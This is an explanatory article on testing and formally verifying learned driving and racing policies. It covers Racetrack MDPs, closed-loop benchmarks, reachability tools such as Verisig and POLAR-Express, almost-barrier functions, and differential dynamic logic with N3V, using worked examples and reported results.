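# Finding and fixing unsafe behaviour in learned driving and racing policies

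## Learned driving policies and how they fail

A driving policy is a rule that determines how a vehicle will next steer, brake or accelerate, based on what it knows of its situation. Engineers can write such a rule by hand, but a learned policy comes from training. It is usually a neural network, a function with a large number of adjustable weights that a training program sets step by step. Nobody can tell from the weights alone what the car will do at a given bend, so finding out requires analysing the network mathematically or running it and watching.

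Learned driving policies vary enormously in size. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) uses a network with fewer than 6,000 weights. It takes in 15 numbers (position, velocity, and distances to the walls and the goal) and picks one of nine accelerations. The large driving models of 2026 take in camera images and return a path for the next few seconds. Both kinds crash where a better policy would not, partly because of how they learn.

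### Copying an expert or maximising reward

Imitation learning trains a policy to match an expert's choices as closely as possible, using demonstrations made up of pairs of a state and the action the expert took in it. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides the field into behaviour cloning, which fits the policy directly to these pairs, and inverse reinforcement learning, which first infers the reward the expert seems to pursue and then trains a policy on it.

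Cloning is limited because its data cover only the states the expert got into. A good driver rarely skids, so the clone has few if any examples of how to recover from a skid. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports an extreme case in which the training data held only successful drives, and the car often kept accelerating after a collision in simulation. A common remedy is dataset aggregation (DAgger), in which the current policy drives, an expert labels every state it reaches with the right action, and the policy trains again on the enlarged data.

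Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each step, and training shifts it towards actions that bring a larger return. The return from time $t$ is the sum of later rewards, each discounted by how long it takes to arrive:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t-1} R_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Gros and colleagues gave a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of between 20 and 50 for hitting a wall, and set $\gamma$ to 0.99. The discounted reward for reaching the goal is then about 91 at the tenth step and about 75 at the thirtieth, so the discount favours short routes.

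Their training method was deep Q-learning. A network $Q(s,a;\theta)$ with weights $\theta$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, and training reduces the loss

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(S_{t+1},a';\theta^-) - Q(S_t,A_t;\theta)\big)^2\Big]$$

The estimate for the current state and action should equal the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. Here $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights, which keeps the target fixed while the network is trained to match it. The trained policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

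The rewards are tuning values and don't measure how bad a crash is. When Gros and colleagues raised the penalty for crashing, their policies learned to stand still or drive in circles. When they lowered it, the policies learned to crash quickly.

### Racetrack and the Markov decision process

Calculating how likely a policy is to crash requires a model of what its actions do. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state, and a function $T$ that gives, for each state and each action available in it, the probability of every possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

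Racetrack, a pen-and-paper game that became a benchmark for planning algorithms, is a small MDP of this kind. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues give the exact rules in *Details of the Racetrack Jani Model*. The car occupies a cell $(x,y)$ of a grid and has an integer velocity $(d_x,d_y)$. Each of the nine actions is an acceleration of $-1$, 0 or $+1$ in each direction. Each step adds the acceleration to the velocity, then adds the new velocity to the position. On a slippery track the acceleration sometimes fails, and the car keeps its old velocity for that step. The car crashes if it leaves the grid or its path crosses a wall cell. The model checks the cells along the path, so a fast car cannot jump over a wall. There is no traffic, and the policy always has the car's exact position and velocity.

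For example, suppose a car is at (3,2) with velocity (2,0), and an acceleration fails with probability 0.2, the usual setting in the 2022 experiments. The policy picks the action $(-1,+1)$.

- With probability 0.8 the acceleration works. The velocity becomes (1,1) and the car moves to (4,3).
- With probability 0.2 it fails. The velocity stays (2,0) and the car moves to (5,2).

If (5,2) is a wall and the path to (4,3) is clear, this one step carries a 20% risk of a crash.

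The MDP leaves open which action the car takes. A fixed policy $\pi$ closes that question, because it names one action for every state. What remains is a Markov chain, a process in which chance alone picks the next state, and in a Markov chain "how likely is a crash from here?" has a definite answer. The crash probability $p_\pi(s)$ is 1 in a crashed state, 0 once the car has reached the goal, and everywhere else the average over what may come next:

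$$p_\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s))(s')\; p_\pi(s')$$

Suppose the policy crashes with probability 0.05 after safely reaching (4,3). Its crash probability at (3,2) is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24.

The goal probability is the chance that the car reaches the goal without crashing first. The goal and crash probabilities can add up to less than 1, since a car that circles forever neither reaches the goal nor crashes. A policy can therefore reduce its crash probability to zero by keeping the car still, so goal probability is the more demanding measure.

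### One decision and the closed loop

Most work on verifying neural networks examines one input and one output at a time, as Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) note in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*. The counterpart in driving is the open-loop test, which shows the policy a recorded situation and scores the plan it returns. In a closed-loop test, the policy and its surroundings run together, and each action changes the next situation. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that an open-loop test scores the policy on the expert's states, while a closed-loop test scores it on the states it brings about itself. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop tests therefore cannot measure how errors accumulate or whether the car recovers from them.

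*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading driving models on an ordinary task, turning at a junction. Four of the models had scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark that grades single four-second plans from recorded scenes, and 86–95% of their plans for turns there passed a strict rule. In closed loop, the six models passed an average of 36% of the turns, while the recorded human drives passed 88–100%. The closed-loop rule was more lenient, so stricter grading cannot explain the drop. Unfamiliar simulators may explain some of it. Models whose developers had trained on or reported results for one of the three closed-loop benchmarks passed 64% of the turns on that benchmark and 36% on the other two.

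The standard explanation is compounding error, in which a small mistake takes the car to a state slightly outside the training data, where the next mistake is larger. Gao and colleagues measured this effect on one of the models, garage. Its plan went outside a one-metre corridor around the human driver's path on 2–3% of frames when it planned from the human's positions inside a junction, and on 12% when it planned from positions it had driven itself into. Rotating the car by only 4° at the junction entry made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, while shifting it sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect.

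In Racetrack, too, a policy can choose single actions well and still drive badly. *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Gros, Höller and colleagues, 2020) compared deep Q-learning with imitators trained on the actions of a shortest-route planner, using a slippery track where accelerations failed 10% of the time. On randomly chosen states, the plain imitators picked the optimal action more often than any other learner, but they also crashed more. From the starting line on the slippery track, the Q-learning policy reached the goal more than 1.5 times as often as even the policy trained with DAgger, though it took more steps. Gros, Höller and colleagues attribute the crashes to the shortest route running close to the walls, where even small errors are dangerous. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the learning method, because the planner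 made no allowance for failed accelerations, while some of the Q-learning runs included them in training.

Open-loop scores can still help to compare two versions of one model, but they are a poor way to choose between models with different architectures. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites work by Waymo, the robotaxi company, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failure rate moved together predictably as models of one architecture grew. This relationship did not hold across architectures.

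### Avoidable and unavoidable failures

A crash counts against a policy only if some other policy would have avoided it. In the worked step above, all nine actions fail with probability 0.2, and every failure sends the car to (5,2), so no choice at (3,2) can bring the risk below 20%. If there was a mistake, the policy made it earlier, when it let the car arrive there at speed 2. Whether a crash was unavoidable therefore always depends on the point in the drive from which it is judged.

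In a small MDP, a program can compute exactly the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy could achieve from each state. Comparing a learned policy with this optimum shows how much of its failure rate was avoidable. Gros and colleagues (2022) did this for a harsh test in which half of all accelerations failed. Even the optimal policy did not always reach the goal, but the learned policy failed more often than the optimal one everywhere except near the goal line.

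Nobody can compute the best possible driving in traffic, so researchers use substitutes for it. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, rewound each simulated crash by two seconds and reran the scene with a changed driver. They first tried up to 100 other parameter settings of the same rule-based planner. If every setting crashed, they switched to a policy trained to pick the action with the lowest estimated risk. In their crossing scenario, the planner crashed in 235 of 15,000 runs. Other parameters would have prevented 102 of those crashes and the cautious policy another 53, leaving 80. At most 80 crashes were therefore unavoidable two seconds before impact, since a better driver might have avoided some of them. Rewinding further might have prevented more.

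*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) uses a cruder, physical criterion. It inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into real camera images, on the path that the car had actually driven, and checked whether six large driving models changed their plans. Most models barely changed them. In the most favourable case, a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, 62% of the plans were still unsafe. Unavoidable collisions probably don't explain these results, because the measured benefit of the models' reactions hardly changed when the paper left out every scene in which braking at 8 m/s² could not prevent the collision. A car at 40 km/h, the top speed in the test, needs about 8 metres to stop at that rate and covers 22 metres in two seconds.

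Testers can also show that a failure is the policy's fault without knowing what the best driver could do. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a testing tool for reinforcement learning, counts a failure as a bug if the policy copes with a harder version of the same situation. The tool found more than 100 such cases on a pole-balancing task. The inference holds as long as the situation the policy failed in is actually the easier one, which is clear when a pole leans less but much harder to judge at a busy junction.

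### What an average conceals

During training, engineers mostly watch the average return, which can hide failures in a small part of the map. With the Racetrack rewards, if every run from a region holding 2% of the starting positions ends in a crash, the average falls by at most 3 points out of 100. Gros and colleagues observed a similar case. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, one policy's average return and its goal probability over the whole map both rose slightly, but its goal probability in an area near the start fell below 0.25, a drop that did not show in the learning curve.

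Discounting can also hide risk. Suppose a risky route reaches the goal in ten steps but ends in a crash at the tenth step one time in ten, while a safe route takes thirty steps. With a crash penalty of 50, the risky route has an expected return of about 77.6 and the safe one 74.7, so a policy that maximises return should take the risky route.

Benchmark scores for large models can also hide differences in how well they handle particular manoeuvres. On HUGSIM, a simulator built from real drives, two of the models that Gao and colleagues tested share a score of 0.46, yet one passes 51% of its turns and the other 68%. When failures are rare, random testing takes many runs to find them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) needed a median of about 1,000 random episodes to find one crash of a simulated driving agent. At that rate, a trial of 300 episodes will probably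 end without a crash.

Researchers have responded with three approaches: proof, estimation and search. A proof shows that no state in a given set can lead to a crash, provided the model of the vehicle and its surroundings is right. Estimation methods simulate the closed loop many times to estimate the probability of a crash, with a stated error bound. Deep statistical model checking does this region by region. Search methods steer the simulator towards dangerous situations to find specific crashes that engineers can replay, but a search that finds no crashes does not prove the policy safe.

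## The case for proving safety in every modelled state

A test run shows what happens from one starting state, and even a 20 cm stretch of floor contains infinitely many starting states. After 1,000 runs without a crash, the crash probability could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), and all the crashes might start in one narrow strip that no run sampled. More crash-free runs lower this upper bound but never bring it to zero. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note in *POLAR-Express* that sampling starting states cannot establish that no run from the full set ends in a collision.

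This gap is more worrying for learned policies because a small change in a network's input can change its output drastically. A safe run from one position is therefore weak evidence that a run starting a centimetre away would also be safe. A proof closes the gap for the modelled car because it covers the whole set of starting states in one calculation.

### Following a set of states

The usual method is reachability analysis, which follows a whole set of states through the closed loop instead of a single car. Wang and colleagues describe the scheme that most tools share:

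1. Take a box of starting states, for example every position within 10 cm of the middle of a hallway.
2. Compute bounds on the policy's output over the whole box, so that any action the network could choose from any state in the box lies within them.
3. Push the box and the action bounds through the vehicle's equations of motion for one control period, the time between two decisions. The result is a set that contains every state the car could pass through in that period.
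4. Check whether this set touches a wall. If it doesn't, take the states at the end of the period as the new box and go back to step 2, until the time limit.

If none of the sets touches a wall, the car cannot crash from any of the starting states before the time limit. The result doesn't extend beyond that limit.

For general nonlinear systems, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the vehicle can reach a given state. The tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and usually some that the car can never reach. If this set doesn't touch the walls, the car can't hit them in the model. If it does touch a wall, the result is "unknown", because the car may not be able to reach the states where they touch. To show that a policy is unsafe, a tool needs a concrete run that ends in a crash.

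This kind of analysis also ignores how likely an event is. On a slippery Racetrack, the set has to include every possible failed acceleration, so a state fails the test whether the car crashes from it once in a million runs or every time.

### How false alarms arise

A small example shows where the surplus comes from. Suppose a car drives down a corridor with walls 2 metres either side of the centre line. Its offset from the centre is $z$, and at each step the policy moves it sideways by $m = -0.5z$. The new offset is $z + m = 0.5z$, so a car that starts within 1 metre of the centre gets closer to it at every step.

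The simplest tools work with intervals. For $z$ in [−1, 1], such a tool computes that $m$ lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. It then adds the two intervals and gets [−1.5, 1.5], three times as wide as the true range. The upper end combines $z = 1$ with $m = 0.5$, but at $z = 1$ the policy outputs $m = -0.5$. The tool's bounds on the policy were exact, so all the error came from treating the offset and the action as independent. One step later the interval is [−2.25, 2.25], which extends past the walls.

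Splitting the box reduces the error. For the half with $z$ in [0, 1], the action lies in [−0.5, 0] and the new offset in [−0.5, 1], which is much tighter. This table gives the largest offset, in metres, that the interval calculation allows after each step:

| Step | True value | One box | Two boxes | Four boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
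| 3 | 0.13 | 3.38 | 1.75 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 5.06 | 2.56 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.59 | 3.81 | 1.92 |

One box is enough to prove safety for one step, two boxes for three steps and four boxes for five. Eight boxes extend the proof by only one more step, to six, because every box still widens by half at each step. The number of boxes also rises steeply with the number of state variables. Halving every side of a box gives 16 boxes for a car with four state variables and 4,096 for a drone with twelve.

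A better remedy is to track how the offset and the action depend on each other. Some tools do this with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. In the corridor, the polynomial after one step is $0.5z$ and the error interval is zero, so there is no false alarm. The output of a real network is not a polynomial, so some error remains and can build up over many steps. Polynomials in many variables also take a lot of computation.

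### The F1/10 racing car

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tested the limits of this method on a real vehicle. They used the F1/10, a model racing car, in a square circuit of hallways with 90-degree right turns. The network received only distances from a LiDAR, a laser scanner, and chose a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees ten times a second. They kept the throttle constant to make the proof manageable.

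For the motion of the car they used a kinematic bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one and ignores skidding:

$$\dot x = v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot y = v\sin\theta,\qquad \dot v = -c_a v + c_a c_m(u-c_h),\qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v}{l_f+l_r}\tan\delta$$

Here $(x,y)$ is the position, $v$ the speed, $\theta$ the heading, $\delta$ the steering angle and $u$ the throttle. The distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear are $l_f$ and $l_r$, both 0.225 m. The team fitted the constants $c_a$, $c_m$ and $c_h$ to the car. With $u = 16$, $c_m = 0.2$ and $c_h = 4$, the speed levels off at 0.2 × (16 − 4) = 2.4 m/s. The full model also includes a slip angle, which is the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel. The team set it to zero because most verification tools did not support the inverse tangent in its formula, and they saw no significant loss of accuracy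 at this speed.

The LiDAR model was harder to analyse. A ray that meets a wall at an angle $\varphi$ from the perpendicular returns the distance $d/\cos\varphi$, where $d$ is the car's distance from that wall. If the wall is half a metre away, turning the car by one degree changes a ray at 10 degrees by about 2 mm and a ray at 80 degrees by about 32 cm. A small uncertainty in the heading therefore causes a large uncertainty in some of the network's inputs. Near a corner, the wall that a ray hits may also depend on the car's exact position. The tool has to follow each combination of rays and walls separately, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

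Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve networks on 21 rays each, using two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and its more stable successor TD3. Each network had two hidden layers of either 64 or 128 neurons. The reward was 10 for each step without a crash and −100 for a crash. Outside the turns, they subtracted 0.05 times the square of the steering angle, partly to produce smooth policies, which are easier to verify. Four more networks used 41 or 61 rays.

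The verification tool was Verisig, which Ivanov, Weimer and Alur (2018), in *Verisig*, had built on a property of smooth activation functions: they solve simple differential equations. For the function tanh, which all the racing networks used, let $h(t) = \tanh(ta)$, where $a$ is the input to a neuron. Then

$$\dot h = a\,(1-h^2),\qquad h(0)=0,\qquad h(1)=\tanh(a)$$

Following this equation for one unit of artificial time gives the neuron's output. Verisig rewrites the whole network this way as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete switches. It then joins this system to the car's equations, and Flow\*, an existing reachability tool based on Taylor models, analyses the two together.

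The team set out to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds. That is 70 decisions, enough to take the car round the first turn and about halfway down the next hallway. They split the starting range into slices 0.5 cm wide, and if the proof failed, they tried 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm.

*Case Study* (2019) verified ten of the twelve networks, up from seven in its preprint. The table groups the final results by network type and adds the later runs on the real car.

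| Training method, hidden layers | Networks verified | Average time per slice | Safe real runs, reflections covered | Safe real runs, hallway unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 2 × 64 | 2 of 3 | 1.1–1.6 hours | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DDPG, 2 × 128 | 2 of 3 | 4.5–4.7 hours | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3, 2 × 64 | 3 of 3 | 1.3–2.4 hours | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3, 2 × 128 | 3 of 3 | 3.8–6.4 hours | 27 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

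The times are for single slices. One of the larger DDPG networks needed 100 slices at an average of 4.7 hours each, or about 19 days of processor time, although an 80-core machine could work on many slices at once. Of the four networks with more rays, only one came close to a full proof. It had 64 neurons per layer and 41 rays, compared with 1,081 in a full scan from this LiDAR. Verisig finished 98 of its 100 slices, and the team stopped the other two after 24 hours. Analysing the networks took only 5–20% of the verification time and the rest went on the car and the LiDAR, so a faster way of analysing networks alone would not have helped much.

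### Where the real car crashed

The team then drove all twelve 21-ray networks in a real hallway of the same dimensions, ten times each with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times each with the hallway unmodified. With the surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs were safe, compared with 72 of 120 in the unmodified hallway.

Ivanov and colleagues traced the crashes to the LiDAR. A shiny surface can deflect a ray so that it never returns, which gives the car the same reading as open space. Some rays failed even in the covered hallway. The proof relied on every ray returning the true distance to the wall, so it did not apply when rays failed to return. The sensor model was otherwise accurate, with more than 90% of the rays that came back falling within 5 cm of its prediction.

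To test this explanation, the team deleted five random rays around the turn in the simulator. Two of the DDPG networks then drove safely in 24% and 51% of simulated runs, and two of the TD3 networks in 75% and 83%. On the real car, in the unmodified hallway, the same DDPG networks had driven safely in zero and four of ten runs, and the TD3 networks in nine of ten each. Even after reproducing the fault, the team could not train a network to cope with it using the algorithms they had.

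They also concluded that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour in the covered hallway. However, the ten verified networks drove safely in 90 of 100 runs there and the two unverified ones in 19 of 20, so the verified networks drove safely no more often than the unverified ones. These counts support the narrower claim that the model was accurate when few rays failed.

How easily a network can be verified may be more informative than whether it can be verified at all. The team interpreted the need for thinner slices as a sign that a network reacts too strongly to its inputs. In the unmodified hallway, networks verified with 0.5 cm slices were safe in 52 of 70 runs, while those that needed 0.2 cm slices were safe in 12 of 30. But all the networks that needed the thinner slices were trained with DDPG, and the one DDPG network verified with 0.5 cm slices was safe in only two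 of ten runs, so the training algorithm explains the difference at least as well as slice width does.

### What later tools can verify

Verisig's successors are much faster. Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express carry Taylor models through the network layer by layer. Wang and colleagues, who developed POLAR-Express, compared these two with five other tools on an adaptive cruise control problem, in which a small network has to keep a safe distance from the car in front. POLAR-Express completed the proof in under 3 seconds and Verisig 2.0 in 33 minutes. Of the other five tools, which pass only ranges of values from one step to the next, two succeeded and three returned "unknown". On a drone model with twelve state variables, POLAR-Express finished in about 9 minutes, while Verisig 2.0 ran for about 5 hours and failed during the first control step.

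The comparison also revealed incorrect results from CORA, a widely used reachability program. The sets it computed for the drone model did not contain the simulated runs, so they were not over-approximations. A proof can be wrong if the software that produces it is wrong, so simulation remains a useful check on that software.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent results from an annual competition in which developers run their tools on shared problems. The 2026 competition had four tools and twelve problems. All four tools took between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds to verify a cruise control problem in which the car in front suddenly brakes. On a drone problem with twelve state variables, the current version of CORA needed 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes and split the starting box into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the property only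 for a box one hundredth as wide.

Training greatly affects how hard a network is to verify. The competition includes two networks for a navigation problem in which a simplified robot has to drive round an obstacle to a goal. The developers trained one with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on sets of neighbouring inputs instead of single points, so that small changes in the input would have less effect. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. CROWN-Reach needed 640 boxes for the first and 25 for the second. Advocates of proof can therefore answer part of the scaling objection by training policies that are easier to verify, although this doesn't help with a policy that somebody else has already trained.

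No tool has yet verified a spacecraft docking manoeuvre over the full set of starting states, even though the simulated runs look stable. Balancing a pole on a moving cart is also hard to verify, because it requires a decision every 0.02 seconds and error can build up with each one. CORA solved this problem only after its developers cut each side of the box of starting states to 40% of its length.

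The choice of model can also change the verification result. Three tools verified a pendulum controller that holds each action for a fixed interval. The fourth, immrax, supports only controllers that update continuously, so it checked a continuous version and found a violation.

Progress on these problems has slowed. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) still described better results than the year before and speed-ups of up to tenfold. In 2026 the tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, though JuliaReach had become several times faster on some of them. The organisers had kept the same problems on purpose because several were unsolved.

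All the networks in the competition have fewer than about a thousand neurons and at most 12 inputs, and none of them takes in images. The 41 LiDAR rays of 2020 were already a larger input, and a camera adds thousands of pixels. To analyse a closed loop, a tool also needs a formula for what the sensor returns in every state. Ivanov and colleagues could write one for flat walls, but nobody has an equivalent for a street in changing light. One way round this is to replace the camera with a generative model, a network that produces images. Katz, Corso and colleagues do this in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, cited in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024). The proof then covers only the images that the generative model can produce, which may not include one that causes a crash.

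### Certifying most of the boundary

Qin, Weng and Gao (2022), in *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, respond to the scaling problem by giving up the demand for a complete proof. Their method starts from barrier functions, which avoid following the car step by step. A barrier function $B$ assigns a number to every state $s$, at least zero in the safe region and negative in the unsafe one. It must also rise along the car's path wherever it is zero:

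$$\dot B(s) = \sum_i \frac{\partial B}{\partial s_i}\, f_i(s,\pi(s)) > 0 \quad\text{wherever } B(s)=0$$

Here $f_i$ is the rate at which the $i$-th state variable changes under the policy $\pi$. If the condition holds all along the boundary, a car that starts inside can never cross it. In the corridor example, suppose the policy steers continuously, so that $\dot z = -0.5z$, and take $B = 1 - z^2$. At the boundary, where $z$ is 1 or −1, $\dot B = z^2 = 1$, so the car stays within 1 metre of the centre forever. This proof only requires checking those two points, instead of computing a sequence of boxes.

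For a complicated vehicle, researchers usually cannot find a function that meets the condition everywhere. An almost-barrier function may violate it on a small part of the boundary, and the size of that part is the measure of safety. Qin and colleagues train a second network to serve as $B$, using states from the policy's own laps as safe examples and states far from those laps as unsafe ones. A program then divides the area around the boundary into small cells and looks for a positive lower bound on $\dot B$ in each. Cells that violate the condition go back into the training data for $B$, and the cycle repeats until the violations stop shrinking.

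They applied this to path-following policies in three simulations without obstacles or other traffic. They certified 99% of the boundary with the simple bicycle model, 86% with a model that includes sideways skidding, and 91% at 20 m/s in TORCS, a racing simulator with detailed vehicle physics. The TORCS result took 587 rounds of retraining. Their policies had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, the same size as the larger F1/10 networks, but the method needs no equations for the vehicle, only the ability to run the simulator.

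The 91% is a share of the boundary that the second network learned, not of all states or all drives. For TORCS, that boundary has only two dimensions, the car's distance from the track centre and its angle to the track. Qin and colleagues filled in the remaining variables from the most similar recorded state. They also estimated the vehicle's motion in each cell from samples, assuming that it changes smoothly between samples. The bounds on the second network are rigorous, but the certificate as a whole still depends on sampling, which the proof was meant to avoid.

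The size of the uncertified part also doesn't measure how often a car will leave through it. The 9% could matter a great deal if the car tends to drift towards that part of the boundary, but it is harmless if the car never goes near it. The method does show where the uncertified parts are, and Qin and colleagues use this to build a monitor that warns a human operator when the car could reach one within 50 time steps, assuming the sharpest bends.

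## The case for listing every unsafe decision

Reachability analysis covers only a limited time, and when it fails it often returns "unknown", which doesn't show an engineer what to repair. Another group of researchers first proves, without looking at any network, which actions keep a car safe forever. They then compute every region of inputs where the network breaks that rule. If there are no such regions, the policy is safe for a drive of any length. Otherwise, the engineer gets a complete list of them.

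A policy can pass a long simulated test and still make many unsafe decisions, which is the main argument for listing them all. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) trained a network to steer an airship round obstacles in gusty wind. The airship flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash, yet their analysis found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the network's input space. The failures needed particular sequences of gusts, which random wind almost never produced.

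### A braking rule for following another car

Suppose a car follows another in a single lane. The gap between them is $g$, the follower's speed is $v_e$ and the front car's speed is $v_f$. The front car can brake at up to $B$, and the follower can count on braking at $b \le B$. The policy makes a decision every $T$ seconds.

In the worst case the front car starts braking fully now and stops after another $v_f^2/(2B)$ metres. Meanwhile the follower applies its chosen acceleration $a$ for $T$ seconds and only then brakes. It stops in time if

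$$v_e T + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v_e+aT)^2}{2b} \;<\; g + \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

The left side is the distance the follower covers before it stops, and the right side is the distance to the front car's stopping point. Comparing the two stopping points is enough, because a front car that brakes at least as hard as the follower cannot touch it and then pull away. A follower that would stop within the $T$ seconds needs a slightly different formula.

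In one example, two cars travel at 20 m/s with a gap of 45 m, $B$ = 8 m/s², $b$ = 5 m/s² and one decision per second. The front car can stop in 25 m, so its stopping point is 70 m ahead of the follower.

| Action for the next second | Distance in that second | Speed afterwards | Braking distance | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 17.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 40 m | safe |
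| Hold speed | 20 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | 60 m | safe |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 22.5 m | 25 m/s | 62.5 m | 85 m | unsafe |

If the follower accelerates and the front car brakes fully, the follower will hit the front car at about 12 m/s, even if it brakes from the next decision onwards.

A rule of this kind, which gives the permitted actions in every state, is a control envelope. Applying it requires looking only one decision ahead, but a car that starts in a safe state and obeys the rule at every decision never hits the car in front. This is because every permitted action leaves the follower able to stop behind the front car by braking. Braking is therefore permitted at the next decision too, and the same argument applies again. If the front car brakes less than fully, its stopping point moves further away, so the follower can still stop behind it.

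### What a theorem prover adds

A derivation by hand can easily miss a case, such as a car that stops between two decisions or reaches its top speed. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for stating and proving claims about systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. The claim about the two cars has this form:

$$\text{init} \rightarrow [(\text{ctrl};\,\text{plant})^*]\; g>0$$

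"ctrl" stands for any action that the envelope permits, and "plant" for the equations of motion until the next decision. The star means that the two alternate any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The whole formula means that if the cars start in a state that satisfies "init", the gap stays positive however long they drive.

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic. A person guides the proof and the software checks each step. The proof relies on a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after each round of decision and motion. For the two cars, the invariant is that the gap is positive and the follower could still brake to a stop behind the front car.

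A second tool, ModelPlex, turns the proven envelope into a formula over the network's inputs and outputs that is true only for permitted actions. The remaining check is that the network's action satisfies this formula in every state that satisfies the invariant. Teuber and colleagues proved that the guarantee then holds for the network over unlimited time. The check contains no equations of motion and runs the network only once per state. This is enough because the invariant connects each decision to the next, although single decisions normally reveal little about the closed loop.

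*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes a drone that needed a guarantee over unlimited time. Marabou, a network verifier, does not support differential equations, and CORA does not support unlimited time, so the team had to replace the goal with two weaker ones. The drone's motion was also too complex for tools such as KeYmaera X. The approach therefore depends on someone first being able to prove an envelope.

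The envelope also has to describe the right system. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues warn that modelling errors in differential dynamic logic can lead engineers to prove a faulty controller safe. For example, if a model contains a contradiction and so has no runs, any claim about all its runs is automatically true.

### Finding every region in a cruise control network

Teuber and colleagues applied their method to a car that approaches another one driving at constant speed. They trained two networks, one with two layers of 64 neurons and another with four. Both took the gap and the relative speed as inputs.

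The envelope contains squares of the speed, while existing network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Their tool, N3V (also called NCubeV), gets round this in four steps:

1. It encloses each curved constraint between straight-line segments.
2. It divides the inputs into pieces that do not overlap and works out which actions would be unsafe in each piece.
3. It passes each piece to an existing verifier, nnenum. The networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is a linear function wherever the same neurons are active. From one unsafe input, the tool can therefore obtain the whole surrounding region with the same active neurons. The search goes on until no unsafe inputs are left.
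4. It removes false alarms. Because the straight segments are only approximate, some regions contain no real violation. For each region, a solver compares the original curved constraint with the linear function that the network computes there.

On the four-layer network, the last step removed between 1,306 and 5,658 regions, depending on the approximation settings. Every remaining region contains at least one input for which the network breaks the rule. This is a stronger result than a reachable set that overlaps a wall, which may be a false alarm. Dividing the work into steps also makes the problem tractable. N3V took 87 seconds on the four-layer network, while six general-purpose solvers all failed on the same problem, some after 12 hours.

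About 3% of the four-layer network's inputs led to unsafe actions, which Teuber and colleagues say "demonstrably resulted in car crashes". They found the crashes by simulating from states sampled in the unsafe regions. In the example they plot, the car is about 5 m behind another car and closing at 25 m/s. The network makes a wrong decision, although full braking would have stopped the car in about 3 m. The 3% is best read as a share of inputs, not as a crash rate in ordinary driving.

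They then retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs inside the unsafe regions. After two rounds, N3V certified the network as safe for unlimited time everywhere except one small region, with gaps of at most 0.08 and relative speeds between −2 and 0.1. They propose a backup controller that brakes there.

For comparison, four reachability tools were run on 0.009% of the states that N3V covers. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety over a 0.1-second period, and the other three returned "unknown". N3V certified the retrained network in 124 seconds. The comparison somewhat favours N3V, because the envelope already contains the hard reasoning about motion, which the other tools have to carry out as they run.

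The "safe for ever" certificate applies only if the car in front never changes speed. The model also allows braking at 100, which is about ten times what a real car can manage if the units are metres and seconds.

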